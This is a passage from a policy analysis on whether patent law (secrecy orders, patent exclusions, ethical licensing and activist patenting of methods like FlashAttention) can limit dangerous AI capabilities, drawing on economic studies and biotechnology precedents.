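6. **Appeal and compensation.** The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Section 183 of the Patent Act also allows a claim for damage caused by the order and for the government's use of the invention. The claim goes first to the agency that requested the order, and an applicant who rejects its offer can sue.
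7. **Penalties.** Someone who knowingly breaks an order faces up to two years in prison and a fine, and may lose the right to a patent.

Secrecy orders come in three types. The first allows the applicant to file in certain other countries, and the second sets rules for handling classified material. The third is a general order for cases that fit neither, including those where an agency outside the Department of Defense requests the order, according to a Federal Register notice.

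A separate rule prevents inventors from avoiding this review by applying abroad first. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence from the Patent Office to file for a patent in another country, unless six months have passed since the American filing and no secrecy order is in force. Gross (2022) traces the rule to 1941 in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. The wartime secrecy law of 1940 had not covered inventions whose owners filed abroad before filing in the United States, so Congress required consent for all foreign filings.

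### The number of orders in force

At the end of the 2017 fiscal year, 5,784 patent applications were under secrecy orders, according to Patent Office data obtained by the Federation of American Scientists (2017), a research group. The Office issued 132 new orders that year and lifted 28. The total had grown slowly from 5,445 in 2013 because agencies renewed most orders each year. It has probably changed since 2017.

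Most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with some government involvement (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The others, known as "John Doe" orders, apply to private inventors whose work the government neither funded nor owns. Of the new orders in 2017, 39 were John Doe orders. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) suggested that these might be open to challenge on constitutional free speech grounds, but knew of no inventor who had tried.

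New orders are rare. By Gross's figures, the Office issued 1,171 from 2005 to 2015, or about one for every 5,000 of the 5.8 million applications it received.

These totals do not identify the inventions, so they do not show whether any order covers AI. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) classifies by technology 725 patents that became public after the Office lifted their orders. The largest groups include radar, ammunition and sonar, but 18 of the patents concern computers and data processing. Their owners applied for them between 1982 and 2000, long before today's AI models. No order on a modern AI system appears to be publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because applicants under an order are not allowed to describe their inventions.

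### Secrecy in the Second World War

Gross studied the effects of using secrecy orders on a large scale. Between July 1940 and the summer of 1945, the Patent Office issued about 11,200 of them, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, in fields including radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and fuel production. Staff from four agencies reviewed sensitive applications. Any one agency's recommendation was enough for an order, but all four had to agree to lift one early. One official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe". In November 1945, the Office lifted nearly all the orders at once.

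Gross first compared firms' patenting in each field before and after the war, according to the share of their wartime applications in that field that had been made secret. Having all of those applications made secret, rather than none, lowered the chance that a firm patented in the field at all between 1946 and 1950 by about 27 percentage points. The effect was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. It was larger for small firms and for firms without government research contracts, for which it was 40 points in 1946–1950. Firms with contracts showed no clear effect, perhaps because they had a customer who could use a secret invention.

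Some of this decline may reflect a switch from patents to trade secrets. Gross thinks firms did less research in the affected fields, since large firms usually respond more than small ones when the choice is only between patenting and secrecy. This inference is reasonable, but patent records don't include inventions that firms kept secret.

Secrecy also delayed sales. Gross searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical company, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly.

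Because the secrecy orders ended together, an application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to measure the effect on other inventors. For firms without research contracts, the chance that any later patent would cite a secret invention was about 13 percentage points higher for 1945 applications than for 1940 ones, relative to open patents in the same field and year. The gap was mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years later. Gross describes this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions, after which inventors took up the ideas again.

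The orders seem to have kept the technology out of print. Before 1945, words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents were no more common in books than comparable words, but they then became noticeably more common. Other wartime security measures may explain part of this pattern. The comparison also covers only published text, so it cannot show what foreign governments learned from spies.

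### Secrecy orders since 1982

It is unclear how far wartime results apply in peacetime, but de Rassenfosse and colleagues provide evidence from a more ordinary period. They began with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders. The orders lasted about four years on average, and the longest lasted 23.

Because nobody can cite a secret patent, the researchers looked at citations to the older patents on which the secret inventions had built. They matched each of these with other patents from the same technical class and year that later inventors had cited equally often up to the date of the secrecy order. The next invention in the sequence then became secret for the first group but was published as usual for the second. If secrecy slows a line of research, later inventors should cite the first group less.

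The study compared 505 patents whose secrecy orders had lasted more than three years with 1,244 patents in a comparison group. While the orders were in force, the secret patents received about 1.4 fewer citations each, against an average of 3.3, a reduction of about 41%. The gap remained five years after the secret patents became public. A statistical model better suited to counts gave a smaller reduction of 29%, so "about 40%" is towards the upper end of the study's main estimates.

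Several checks support this interpretation. Orders of less than a year had no detectable effect, as expected, because the Office then did not publish applications until it granted them. A measure based on the similarity of patent texts also showed a decline. The effect appeared among firms with no defence contracts, which were less likely to be hiding similar work of their own. It was clearest among inventors more than 500 kilometres away. There was no significant effect among nearby inventors, who could learn about the field in other ways.

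The study can't separate the effect of the missing patent document from the effect of the ban on discussing the invention. It also leaves out inventions that are still secret, which may be the most dangerous. De Rassenfosse and colleagues caution that results for forced secrecy may not apply to companies that choose secrecy.

An agency trying to contain a dangerous method may want fewer follow-on inventions. But citations can't be used to tell a better weapon from a better defence against it. A secrecy order on a method of finding software flaws would slow defenders as well as attackers.

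### Publishing a dangerous invention

To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it work. If the invention is dangerous, that description can itself be a hazard, and a patent does not stop someone who intends to break the law from reading it.

The government's wartime attempt to own the field of atomic energy required detailed patent applications. Sealing them let it keep its claims without publishing the contents. When the Patent Office lifted its wartime secrecy orders in 1945, Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, made sure that the bomb project's applications remained sealed. According to Gross, fewer than 800 orders were left by the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. Wellerstein has collected some of the bomb patents that are no longer secret. Such secrecy can last for decades. Two wartime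 applications on cryptography became public only in 2000.

In *Brueckner*, by contrast, the government never classified the fusion pellet application, and the court's published opinion prints two of the claims, including the material of each layer and the approximate size of the core. A reader would still need a powerful laser, uranium and tritium (a rare form of hydrogen) to use them, which limits the harm that the text can do.

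A training method for an AI model may have less of this protection. To use it, a reader would need data and computing power, which are ordinary commercial goods, although a frontier model takes a great deal of both. If a would-be attacker mainly lacks the method, then publishing it matters more than it did for the pellet.

A secrecy order can prevent publication only if the agency acts early enough. Patent applications usually stay unpublished for 18 months, which gives officials time to review them. But AI researchers often post their results online soon after finishing the work, and an order cannot undo that disclosure. Even during the war, officials could lift an order if the enemy already had comparable technology.

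### Why the procedure misses most frontier AI

The Invention Secrecy Act applies only after someone files a patent application. If a company never files, the Patent Office has nothing to screen and cannot issue a secrecy order. The foreign-filing licence requirement also covers only patent applications, not transfers of the AI model itself.

Frontier developers already protect their work mainly by keeping it secret, and the possibility of a secrecy order gives them another reason not to file for patents. Gross suggests that some firms might avoid patents for this reason, and officials who discussed a peacetime secrecy law in 1945 worried that it would lead inventors to hide their inventions.

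An application might also leave out the most dangerous part of a model. A patent on a training method has to explain the method, but it need not include the resulting weights. If the company with the exploit-writing model applied for a patent and received a secrecy order, the order would cover the invention in the application, so the company could not publish the method or explain it to customers. The company could still use the method internally to train stronger models, and might be able to sell access to them if customers could not work out the method from the product.

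Extending secrecy orders to more inventions would not solve this. In 2012, the Patent Office asked for comments on a House of Representatives proposal to cover inventions important to "economic security", meaning American firms' ability to profit from their research. Gross reports that business groups objected that the change would deprive inventors of technical information and push research out of the American patent system. A broad secrecy rule for AI patents would give companies the same reason to stop filing.

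The Atomic Energy Act offers a better model for finding inventions, because its 180-day reporting duty applies even to someone who never seeks a patent. A similar rule for AI could require developers to tell the government when they discover a dangerous capability or a method that produces one. Defining what to report would be the hardest part. Nuclear inventors can usually tell whether their work involves atomic energy, but a general training method might improve both a model's medical knowledge and its ability to attack networks. A duty based on test results would be easier to apply than one based on an invention's possible uses, but it would depend on the developer running the tests.

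A reporting duty would only give the government information. The government would need separate authority to stop a developer from publishing or selling what it had reported. Any general power to keep AI research secret would have to satisfy constitutional limits on restricting speech.

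## Would refusing patents slow dangerous AI?

Refusing patents would probably slow dangerous AI very little, and it could put a dangerous method into more hands. A patent exclusion, a rule that nobody can patent a given class of inventions, can slow work on them only by making it less profitable. The argument that it would do so has four premises:

1. Developers invest in a dangerous capability because they expect to profit from it.
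2. Patents supply a material part of that profit.
3. If a government refuses the patents, developers lose that part and cannot make it up elsewhere.
4. When developers invest less, the world ends up with less dangerous capability.

The argument needs all four. It suits an invention that is expensive to develop and easy to copy, such as a new drug. A frontier AI model is also expensive to develop, but its developer usually doesn't need a patent to stop others from copying it.

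### Why developers invest

Expected profit explains much of the spending on frontier AI. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, mostly from venture capital investors, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). These investors are paying for general-purpose models, which can also have dangerous capabilities. For example, training a model to repair software also trains it, to some extent, to find flaws. If a patent office refused every patent on writing exploits, the developer would still have the same commercial reason to train the model.

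Armed forces also provide money through contracts, which let a supplier earn a return without excluding anyone from the technology. Gross's wartime evidence fits this, since secrecy orders had no clear effect on later patenting by firms with government research contracts. There is little recent evidence about military demand for AI. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) describes a dispute in February 2026 between the US military and Anthropic, which called the government's measures against it "retaliatory and punitive". The dispute suggests that the military cares about its access to frontier models, but it doesn't show how much the military would pay for a particular capability.

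### How AI laboratories use patents

The leading AI laboratories file few patents compared with the large technology companies. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reports that IFI Claims, a patent data company, counted 27 American applications by OpenAI in 2025 and seven by Anthropic. DeepSeek and xAI filed none on AI. Google filed 671 and Microsoft 585. Outside counts can miss recent applications that are still unpublished, but the gap is wide.

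OpenAI's patents also mostly cover products. *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), by the commercial patent research firm PatentVest, counts 69 patent families, each a group of filings on one invention. OpenAI filed 49 of them and got the other 20 by acquiring two start-ups. PatentVest's table lists six filings under training, scaling and safety, so its claim that no family covers a model's architecture, its initial training or the methods that make it behave as intended seems too strong. Most of the other filings cover features such as editing documents, generating video and remembering past conversations.

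OpenAI wanted its early patents quickly. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) counts nine grants, some within ten months of filing, and speculates that the company meant to enforce them or bargain with them. In October 2024 OpenAI promised not to sue first, and its *Our approach to patents* (2025) commits it to using its patents only defensively, unless the other party threatens or brings a claim against it or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

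It is unclear how much OpenAI gives up under this pledge. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) notes that OpenAI can still countersue, and quotes attorneys who thought the company might be preparing for lawsuits. Crouch (2024) suspects that the pledge is more public relations than commitment because its terms are ambiguous. For example, OpenAI does not define "harm" and might argue that it includes aggressive competition. *OpenAI's patent pledge*, a legal article, examines whether the company could revoke the pledge.

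Some of OpenAI's competitors have made a firmer arrangement. In April 2026 the Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, announced that Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft had founded it to share patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Members license these patents to one another worldwide without royalties, for a fee of $25,000 a year, according to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026). ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* (2026) reports SAIL's stated reason, which is that patent disputes raise costs and divert money from research. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI had not joined when Scherer (2026) described the scheme in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*.

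A company that lets its rivals use its patents for free does not expect to earn much by excluding them. This is decent evidence against the second premise, but SAIL members can still sue outsiders, and the licence does not cover hardware, user applications or versions of a model built for a specific field. A tool for finding software flaws may well fall outside the licence, and a member could then keep its patent on the tool to itself.

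Patents probably matter more to small companies than to large ones. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) cites research showing that patents help small firms attract venture capital. A start-up with one method of automated hacking and no data centre might lose its investors if it could not patent the method. Refusing such patents could therefore discourage the start-up while barely affecting the laboratories that build the most capable models.

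### What developers would use instead

The obvious substitute for a patent is secrecy, which *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as already the default protection for algorithms. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that leading companies publish fewer papers on their improvements. Refusing patents would give them another reason to publish less.

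More secrecy might reduce risk, since fewer outsiders would learn a dangerous method. It would also leave regulators and independent researchers knowing less, and someone could still steal the method. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that developers and governments have probably neglected the security of such algorithmic secrets more than that of model weights.

An exclusion would also rule out patent buyouts, in which a government pays an inventor for a patent. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* raises these as a possible way to control a dangerous advance while rewarding whoever made it. A buyout would not withdraw the published description, but it would give the developer a reason to tell the government about the method.

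Developers have several other ways to profit:

- **Computing power.** Anthropic expanded agreements in 2026 to buy several gigawatts of capacity, as Cravath reports. A rival that learns a training method still needs comparable hardware to use it at the same scale.
- **Data.** A company can train on records of how its own customers use its products, which a competitor cannot download.
- **Speed.** A developer that releases a better model every few months can earn most of its money from each one before a patent office finishes examining an application.
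- **Brand.** In Italy, six to seven times as many firms hold AI trademarks as hold AI patents, according to *Measuring AI innovation with trademark data* (2026). Many of these firms apply AI and do not develop it, so this is only weak evidence about frontier laboratories.

Competition for speed may be the hardest of these pressures for a government to influence through patent law. Cravath notes that in February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and no longer commits to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous research if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Refusing patents would not ease that pressure.

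### The economic evidence

Galasso and Schankerman studied what happens to later inventions when a court cancels a patent. The Federal Circuit assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges are more likely than others to cancel patents, so chance partly decides each outcome. The researchers used this randomness to separate the effect of cancellation from other differences between cancelled and surviving patents. They examined 1,357 decisions and counted how often other companies' later patents cited the disputed patent in the five years after the decision.

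Cancelling a patent increased these citations by about 50% on average. The increase appeared only after two years, which suggests that it came from new inventors entering the field rather than from publicity about the case. The estimated increase was 178% in computers and communications, but drugs, chemicals and mechanical inventions showed no effect. Nearly all of the increase came from small firms building on the patents of large ones. The paper's explanation is that licence negotiations often fail between such firms, especially where many owners hold patents on parts of one product.

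The result for computers is the closest available to AI, and it counts against excluding dangerous methods from patents. If Google or IBM held an enforceable patent on a dangerous method, removing it might well lead small companies that had avoided the method to start working on it. However, the sample consists of valuable patents that their owners litigated in an appeal court. If AI laboratories do not enforce their patents, few rivals are being held back, so removing the patents would have little effect on them.

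Galasso and Schankerman also warn against using the effects of cancelling one patent to predict the effects of abolishing patents. The owner of a cancelled patent did its research expecting to keep the patent, and had already published the method. If a whole class of patents were unavailable from the start, incentives for research might fall, perhaps sharply, and inventors would favour work they could keep secret. The study does not measure either effect.

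Gene patents are a contrasting case. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. They found that patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so they used two methods designed to separate the patent's effect from the gene's value. Both suggested that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later work.

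If AI patents resembled the gene patents that Sampat and Williams studied, refusing them would neither spread a method nor hold back the people who build on it. AI patents are probably closer to the computer patents in Galasso and Schankerman's sample, because a software product can draw on many patents with different owners. Sampat and Williams also do not show how the prospect of a patent affected the original research, since the applicants had already found the genes when the Patent Office ruled on their applications.

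Surveys give more direct evidence about incentives. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories. In most industries, firms emphasized patents least and secrecy and being first to market most as ways to protect their profits. These are managers' opinions from long before modern AI. But secrecy should protect a model on a company's own servers better than a machine that a competitor can buy and take apart, so frontier developers probably need patents even less than those manufacturers did.

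None of this evidence establishes that an exclusion would leave investment unchanged, but it gives reason to doubt that the effect would be large. A patent is profitable mainly because it keeps rivals out or makes them pay. Refusing AI patents will therefore reduce investment substantially only if they are worth a lot, and in that case it will also let in the rivals that the patents were keeping out.

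### When total risk falls

A numerical example shows how these two effects compare. Take the company with the training method for writing exploits, and suppose that it is still deciding how much to spend on developing the method. The figures are invented:

- It would spend $100 million if it could get a patent and $80 million if it could not.
- Every $10 million adds five percentage points to the chance that the method works.
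- With a patent, the company and three licensees would use the method. Without one, ten companies would use it if it became known.
- Each user has a 2% chance per year of causing a serious incident through misuse, an accident or a leak.

| | Chance that the method works | Users if it works | Expected incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent granted | 50% | 4 | 0.04 |
| Patent refused, method spreads | 40% | 10 | 0.08 |
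| Patent refused, method stays secret | 40% | 1 | 0.008 |

Refusing the patent cuts the company's investment by a fifth, but the expected number of incidents doubles if the method spreads. If the company keeps the method to itself, the number falls by four fifths, mostly because there are fewer users.

Expected incidents equal *p* × *n* × *h*, where *p* is the chance that the method works, *n* is the number of users and *h* is the chance that each user causes an incident. If *h* stays the same, refusing the patent reduces risk only if it lowers *p* × *n*. Here *p* × *n* is 2 with the patent, so if the method has a 40% chance of working without the patent, there would have to be fewer than five users. With ten users, the chance of success would have to fall below 20%, which would require the company to cut its spending by more than 60%. Alternatively, the company's chance of keeping the method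 secret would have to be more than five in nine (about 56%).

The assumption that every user is equally dangerous is doubtful because criminals ignore patents. The companies that a patent keeps out are law-abiding, and some of them would use the method to repair software. If the six newcomers were safer than the original four, refusal would do less damage. In this example, it would reduce the total risk only if each newcomer's risk were below about 0.33% a year, a sixth of each original user's risk.

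The example also overstates the exclusion's effect because it leaves out competing developers. If a laboratory that never files patents is working on the same method, the exclusion will reduce the chance that anyone succeeds by less than it reduces the company's own chance. Keeping the method secret also protects the public less if the company sells access to the resulting model, because its customers can then use it too, although the company can still cut them off.

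### Drafting an exclusion

A legislature would also have to define the inventions it wanted to exclude, which it could do by method, capability or use.

An exclusion by method might read: "No patent shall be granted for training a model on successful and failed attempts to exploit software." An examiner could apply this fairly easily, because patent applications describe methods. But it would also bar patents on training a bank's tool to find security holes in its own systems, and it would not cover a model that learned to write exploits from ordinary programming work. Widening it to all training by trial and error would exclude a large part of machine learning from patenting and probably breach the TRIPS rule against discriminating between fields of technology.

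PatentVest describes an OpenAI patent on a method for training a model to operate a computer. A small model first learns from hand-labelled video which clicks and keystrokes produced each change on a screen. It then labels a much larger collection of internet video, and a second model learns from that collection. The method could help to train an office assistant or an agent that breaks into networks, and an examiner cannot tell from the steps alone which of these a developer will build.

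Refusing patents on everything SAIL's licence covers would not help either. The licence covers foundation models and the software that supports them, including training software. According to Scherer, about 41% of Anthropic's patent portfolio would probably qualify, compared with 4.3% of IBM's and 3% of Microsoft's. The policy would therefore take away a large share of Anthropic's patents, most of them presumably harmless. It would also still allow patents on models adapted to a specific field, which could include a purpose-built hacking tool.

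A legislature might instead exclude any "AI system able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help". This definition by **capability** describes the danger most closely, but an examiner would have to test the trained model to apply it, and that model may not exist yet. Adding a test score would make the rule more precise, but the applicant could then leave the test out of the application.

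A capability exclusion would also block patents on safety features. Another OpenAI patent application covers software that lets a model control other programs on a computer. The invention includes a check that reads the model's description of its next action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous. If the law barred patents on agents that can control arbitrary software, OpenAI could not patent this version of the check.

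An exclusion by **use** could bar patents on "using AI to enter a computer system without authority". It would affect few legitimate products, although it might cover tools for police with a warrant if it did not specify whose authority counts. But applicants could avoid the exclusion by describing the same steps as a security test. They can already avoid the European morality rule this way, so the exclusion would add little to that rule. The American ban on atomic weapons patents has a similar gap.

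No wording removes these problems, because patent applications mostly leave out the information that separates a dangerous system from a safe one. Of the three, the exclusion by use wrongly denies patents to the fewest legitimate inventors, but it also has the least effect on what companies develop.

### Refusing on principle

Engel and Faber's reason for keeping a moral exclusion is that the state should not officially protect such inventions. This reason does not depend on predictions about investment or the number of users, and it is easiest to defend as an argument about reward. A patent lets its owner obtain injunctions and damages from the courts, and often charge the public higher prices. If an invention's only purpose is to extort money from hospitals by disabling their computers, a government has good reason not to give its owner these benefits.

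The usual objection is that granting a patent does not imply approval of the invention. This is a good answer to the claim that patents *endorse* inventions, since patent offices grant thousands of patents on useless or ugly products and nobody takes these as recommendations. It is a weaker answer to the claim that patents *reward* inventions, because the right to exclude others can be valuable whether or not the state approves.

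Another objection is that refusing a patent lets anyone copy the harmful method, which is worse for the public than rewarding one inventor. But the state can prohibit the harmful conduct separately, as criminal law already does for extortion. The objection is stronger when the method is dangerous but the conduct is lawful, because a patent owner might have restricted the method's use.

Governments could also be accused of inconsistency if they refuse patents on cyberweapons while paying contractors to build them. But a patent ban need not express disapproval. Under the atomic weapons rule, Congress banned patents on the weapons but allowed their inventors to apply for awards. A government that wants such work for its own defence can reasonably pay for it while declining to create private rights in it. It should then justify the ban as a means of public control, rather than claim that the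 invention is too immoral to reward.

The argument from reward is strongest when an invention has no substantial legitimate use. A patent on a dual-use method also rewards the benefit to defenders, and refusing it penalises a security company for what a criminal might do. This supports a narrow exclusion for inventions whose only described use is seriously harmful. The exclusion would have little downside because few people would apply for such patents, but for the same reason a government should not count it as a measure that reduces the danger from AI.

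## Can a patent owner keep a dangerous method off the market?

A patent lets its owner exclude others from using an invention, and some owners have used this right to stop uses they thought were wrong. To restrict an AI method this way, an owner would need a valid patent, evidence of who was using the method, and a court willing to order those users to stop. Each of these is harder to get for AI methods than for the biotechnology inventions whose patents inspired the idea.

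### Ethical licensing and CRISPR

In ethical licensing, a patent owner licenses an invention but forbids uses the owner considers unethical. The best-known case concerns CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen point. The Broad Institute, a research centre linked to MIT and Harvard, owns important American patents on using CRISPR in plant and animal cells.

In 2014 the Broad gave Editas Medicine an exclusive licence to develop human treatments. According to *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017), Editas agreed not to modify human embryos or germ cells (eggs and sperm) for any purpose, or to modify animal cells to produce organs for transplant into people.

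The Broad added three agricultural bars when it licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto in 2016. Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, sets them out on the institute's behalf:

- Licensees may not build a gene drive, which spreads a chosen gene through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria, but it could also disrupt ecosystems.
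- They may not create sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. They may still work on plants that are naturally sterile.
- They may not modify tobacco, except for research that is not aimed at selling tobacco or to manufacture other products, such as therapeutic proteins.

The Broad has kept these terms. The Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* notes that its later joint licence with the seed company Pioneer includes all three agricultural bars. The institute's *Licensing gene editing systems* says that it does not license any of its gene editing technologies for human germline editing, which makes changes that a person's descendants would inherit. The Broad has granted more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014. Academic and non-profit researchers need no written licence, so the written terms mainly bind companies.

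Unlike a contract, a patent also binds people who never agreed to it. A company that uses the Broad's patented method to edit embryos without a licence infringes the patent, wherever it learned the technique.

### Esvelt's gene drive patents

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, wanted to use patents to make other scientists work in the open. MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016) reports that he worked out how to build a gene drive with CRISPR in 2014, mostly on paper, and that Harvard filed a patent application naming him. In 2016 he proposed to demand that university scientists disclose their gene drive experiments before starting them and follow agreed rules to stop altered animals from escaping. He compared the plan to "copyleft", programmers' use of copyright to keep software open.

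A few months after Esvelt had the idea, a laboratory in California came up with it independently and made a gene drive that turned fruit flies yellow. Esvelt thought the laboratory's safety precautions were inadequate, but his patent application was still pending, so he could not use it to stop the work. Even a granted patent might not have helped much, because American patent owners traditionally do not enforce their rights against basic researchers. Jacob Sherkow, a patent scholar, told MIT Technology Review that Esvelt could impose his conditions but might have to sue people to enforce them.

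Esvelt also argues in *Gene drive should be a nonprofit technology* that only nonprofits should develop gene drives for the foreseeable future. In slides for the European Parliament, Esvelt (2020) claimed that intellectual property already prevents for-profit use. In the same slides, he called for a registry in which scientists would have to propose experiments openly and find a community to sponsor them, so he evidently did not think patents were enough.

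### Compliance and enforcement

Neither the Broad nor Esvelt appears to have taken anyone to court over these limits. Licence disputes are often private, so this does not prove that every licensee has complied. Some of the bars may also have restricted little that licensees wanted to do. Rozen notes, for example, that no company had commercially deployed sterile seeds, although the idea was more than 30 years old.

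Stanford Law School's *Using Patents as a Gavel* describes an older set of patents with a better record of enforcement. In 1993 a team at Duke University led by Alan Roses linked a variant of the APOE gene to Alzheimer's disease. Duke licensed its patents exclusively to Athena Diagnostics. Roses believed the gene could not show who would develop the disease, so the licence allowed tests only on patients already diagnosed with dementia.

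In March 2008 Smart Genetics, which had a sublicence from Athena, began selling tests of Alzheimer's risk directly to the public. Duke wrote to it repeatedly, saying that this broke the terms. Smart Genetics stopped selling the tests and had closed by October, though Duke's letters may not have been the only reason. When 23andMe announced a similar test in 2011, Roses publicly pointed to Duke's patent. In 2012 the Supreme Court's decision in *Mayo v. Prometheus* cast doubt on the validity of such patents, and Duke's control over the market weakened. Courts now use a test drawn partly from *Mayo* to find AI patents abstract, so an activist's AI patent could fail in the same way.

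Human germline editing shows the limits of a licence more clearly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. *Human genome editing* reports that a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. According to *Can gene editing reduce postharvest waste and loss*, the University of California holds the CRISPR rights in China, so the Broad's refusal to license germline editing probably had little legal force there.

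More recently, several start-ups have announced plans to edit embryos. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) reports that two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, suggested they would use base and prime editing, newer methods that the Broad licenses for other purposes. Preventive still raised about $30 million. It is considering the United Arab Emirates as a location because the United States bans embryo editing, according to Business Standard (2025). Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026, but its co-founder blamed a conflict between the founders (Undark, 2026). The Broad's policy has therefore not deterred investors, and it is too early to know whether it will keep a product off the market.

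### Patenting AI methods in order to block them

*Patent Trolling to Save the World*, an internet forum post, proposes a more drastic use of patents. A patent troll is a company that makes no products and earns money by suing others for infringement. The post suggests that "activist" trolls could invent harmful but profitable technologies before anyone else does, patent them, and refuse to license them. A nonprofit could also buy such patents from inventors, who might accept a lower price for a good cause. The author admits to knowing next to nothing about patent law and asks for corrections.

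A broader version of the idea is to patent every conceivable design for artificial general intelligence (a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people) and license none of them until someone has shown that they are safe.

The forum post's main AI example is FlashAttention, a technique published in 2022. Most large language models use a step called attention, which works out how each piece of a text relates to the others. FlashAttention does this calculation in small blocks that fit into a chip's fastest memory, which gives the same result but reduces the time the chip spends moving data. The post argues that if an activist had owned a patent on FlashAttention, language models would have been slower and less profitable, and fewer researchers would have worked on dangerous capabilities.

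### Obtaining a patent that covers what laboratories do

An invention must be new when the inventor applies for a patent. American law gives inventors a year to apply after publishing their own work, but European law generally gives them no grace period. It is therefore too late to patent the original FlashAttention method, unless its inventors applied in time. To block the next such method, an activist would have to invent it before laboratories that spend billions of dollars on research do.

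One commenter on the post suggests the cheaper approach of patenting many untested ideas and waiting for someone else to make one work. American law does not require a working model, but Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021) explain in *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* that an application must still meet the usual requirements of disclosure and non-obviousness. A vague application would probably fail, and adding detail would give other developers instructions for the method.

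Another question in the post is whether FlashAttention is an unpatentable abstract idea. It is a better candidate for a patent than most AI methods because it improves how a computer uses its memory, which is close to the kind of improvement that succeeded in *Desjardins*, but a court might still treat it as mathematics.

The wording of the claims is another difficulty. A company infringes a claim only if it uses every element, or a close equivalent. If the claim specified the order in which the chip processes the blocks, a laboratory could try a different order. If the claim covered any calculation of attention in blocks, it would be harder to avoid but more likely to cover something others had already published, which would make it invalid. Developers have also released faster versions of FlashAttention for newer chips. A patent on the original would cover them only if they kept everything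 in the claim.

### Detecting use and paying for a lawsuit

Patent owners have to find infringers themselves. FlashAttention, for example, gives the same result as ordinary attention, so a customer could not identify it from a model's answers. An activist who owns a patent might find evidence in published code, research papers or job advertisements, and open-weight models are easier to check because developers usually release code with them. A court can order a laboratory to hand over its internal records, but the owner must first file a complaint with enough facts to make infringement plausible. *Patent Trolling to Save the World* concedes that secretive laboratories could probably get away with using a patented method.

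An American patent case that goes to trial commonly costs each side millions of dollars, and more if the defendant also asks the Patent Office to cancel the patent. A commenter on the post thinks an activist would need hundreds of millions of dollars to influence AI laboratories, but might start with less and build up funds by winning cases.

An activist patent owner could win large sums by suing, since damages in major American patent disputes now often exceed $1 billion, according to Scheinerman and Sherkow. But a defendant that settles normally gets a licence in return, so an activist that paid its lawyers out of settlements would be licensing the method it wanted to keep off the market.

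### The test for an injunction

To keep a method off the market, the activist needs an injunction, which is a court order to stop using it. American courts once granted injunctions almost automatically to patent owners who won. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) the Supreme Court ended that practice. An owner must now show that:

1. it has suffered an injury that cannot be repaired;
2. money would not adequately compensate for that injury;
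3. an injunction is justified when the court compares the hardship to each side; and
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

An activist who sells no product cannot point to lost customers, as an owner with a competing product can. It could argue that money is no remedy because it has never offered a licence at any price, unlike an ordinary patent troll, which sells licences and so shows that it will accept money. The Supreme Court also declined in *eBay* to rule out injunctions for owners who do not use their inventions, citing *Continental Paper Bag* (1908), in which it had upheld an injunction for a company that was not using its patent.

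The first requirement concerns injury to the patent owner, but the activist is worried about danger to the public. That danger would count under the fourth requirement, where a judge would have to weigh it against the benefits to everyone who uses the technology. A judge would probably hesitate to shut down a widely used AI service on this ground unless a legislature or regulator had already found the method dangerous. If the court refused an injunction, the laboratory could keep using FlashAttention and pay a royalty, so the patent would make the method more expensive to use without keeping it off the market.

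The Broad would have a somewhat easier case against a company that edited embryos, because it could show that it had consistently refused to license that use and that public authorities also disapprove of it.

### Uses that the owner cannot prevent

*Patent Trolling to Save the World* raises the concern that a research exemption would protect academics. The American exemption is very narrow. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit limited it to amusement, idle curiosity and strictly philosophical inquiry, and held that even a university's ordinary research can fall outside it. Many European countries have a broader exemption for experiments on the patented invention itself, but a laboratory that trains a language model with FlashAttention is using it as a tool. The larger obstacle is the custom of not suing academics. The post argues that research usually declines when industry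 cannot use the results, so a patent that binds only companies would still slow the field.

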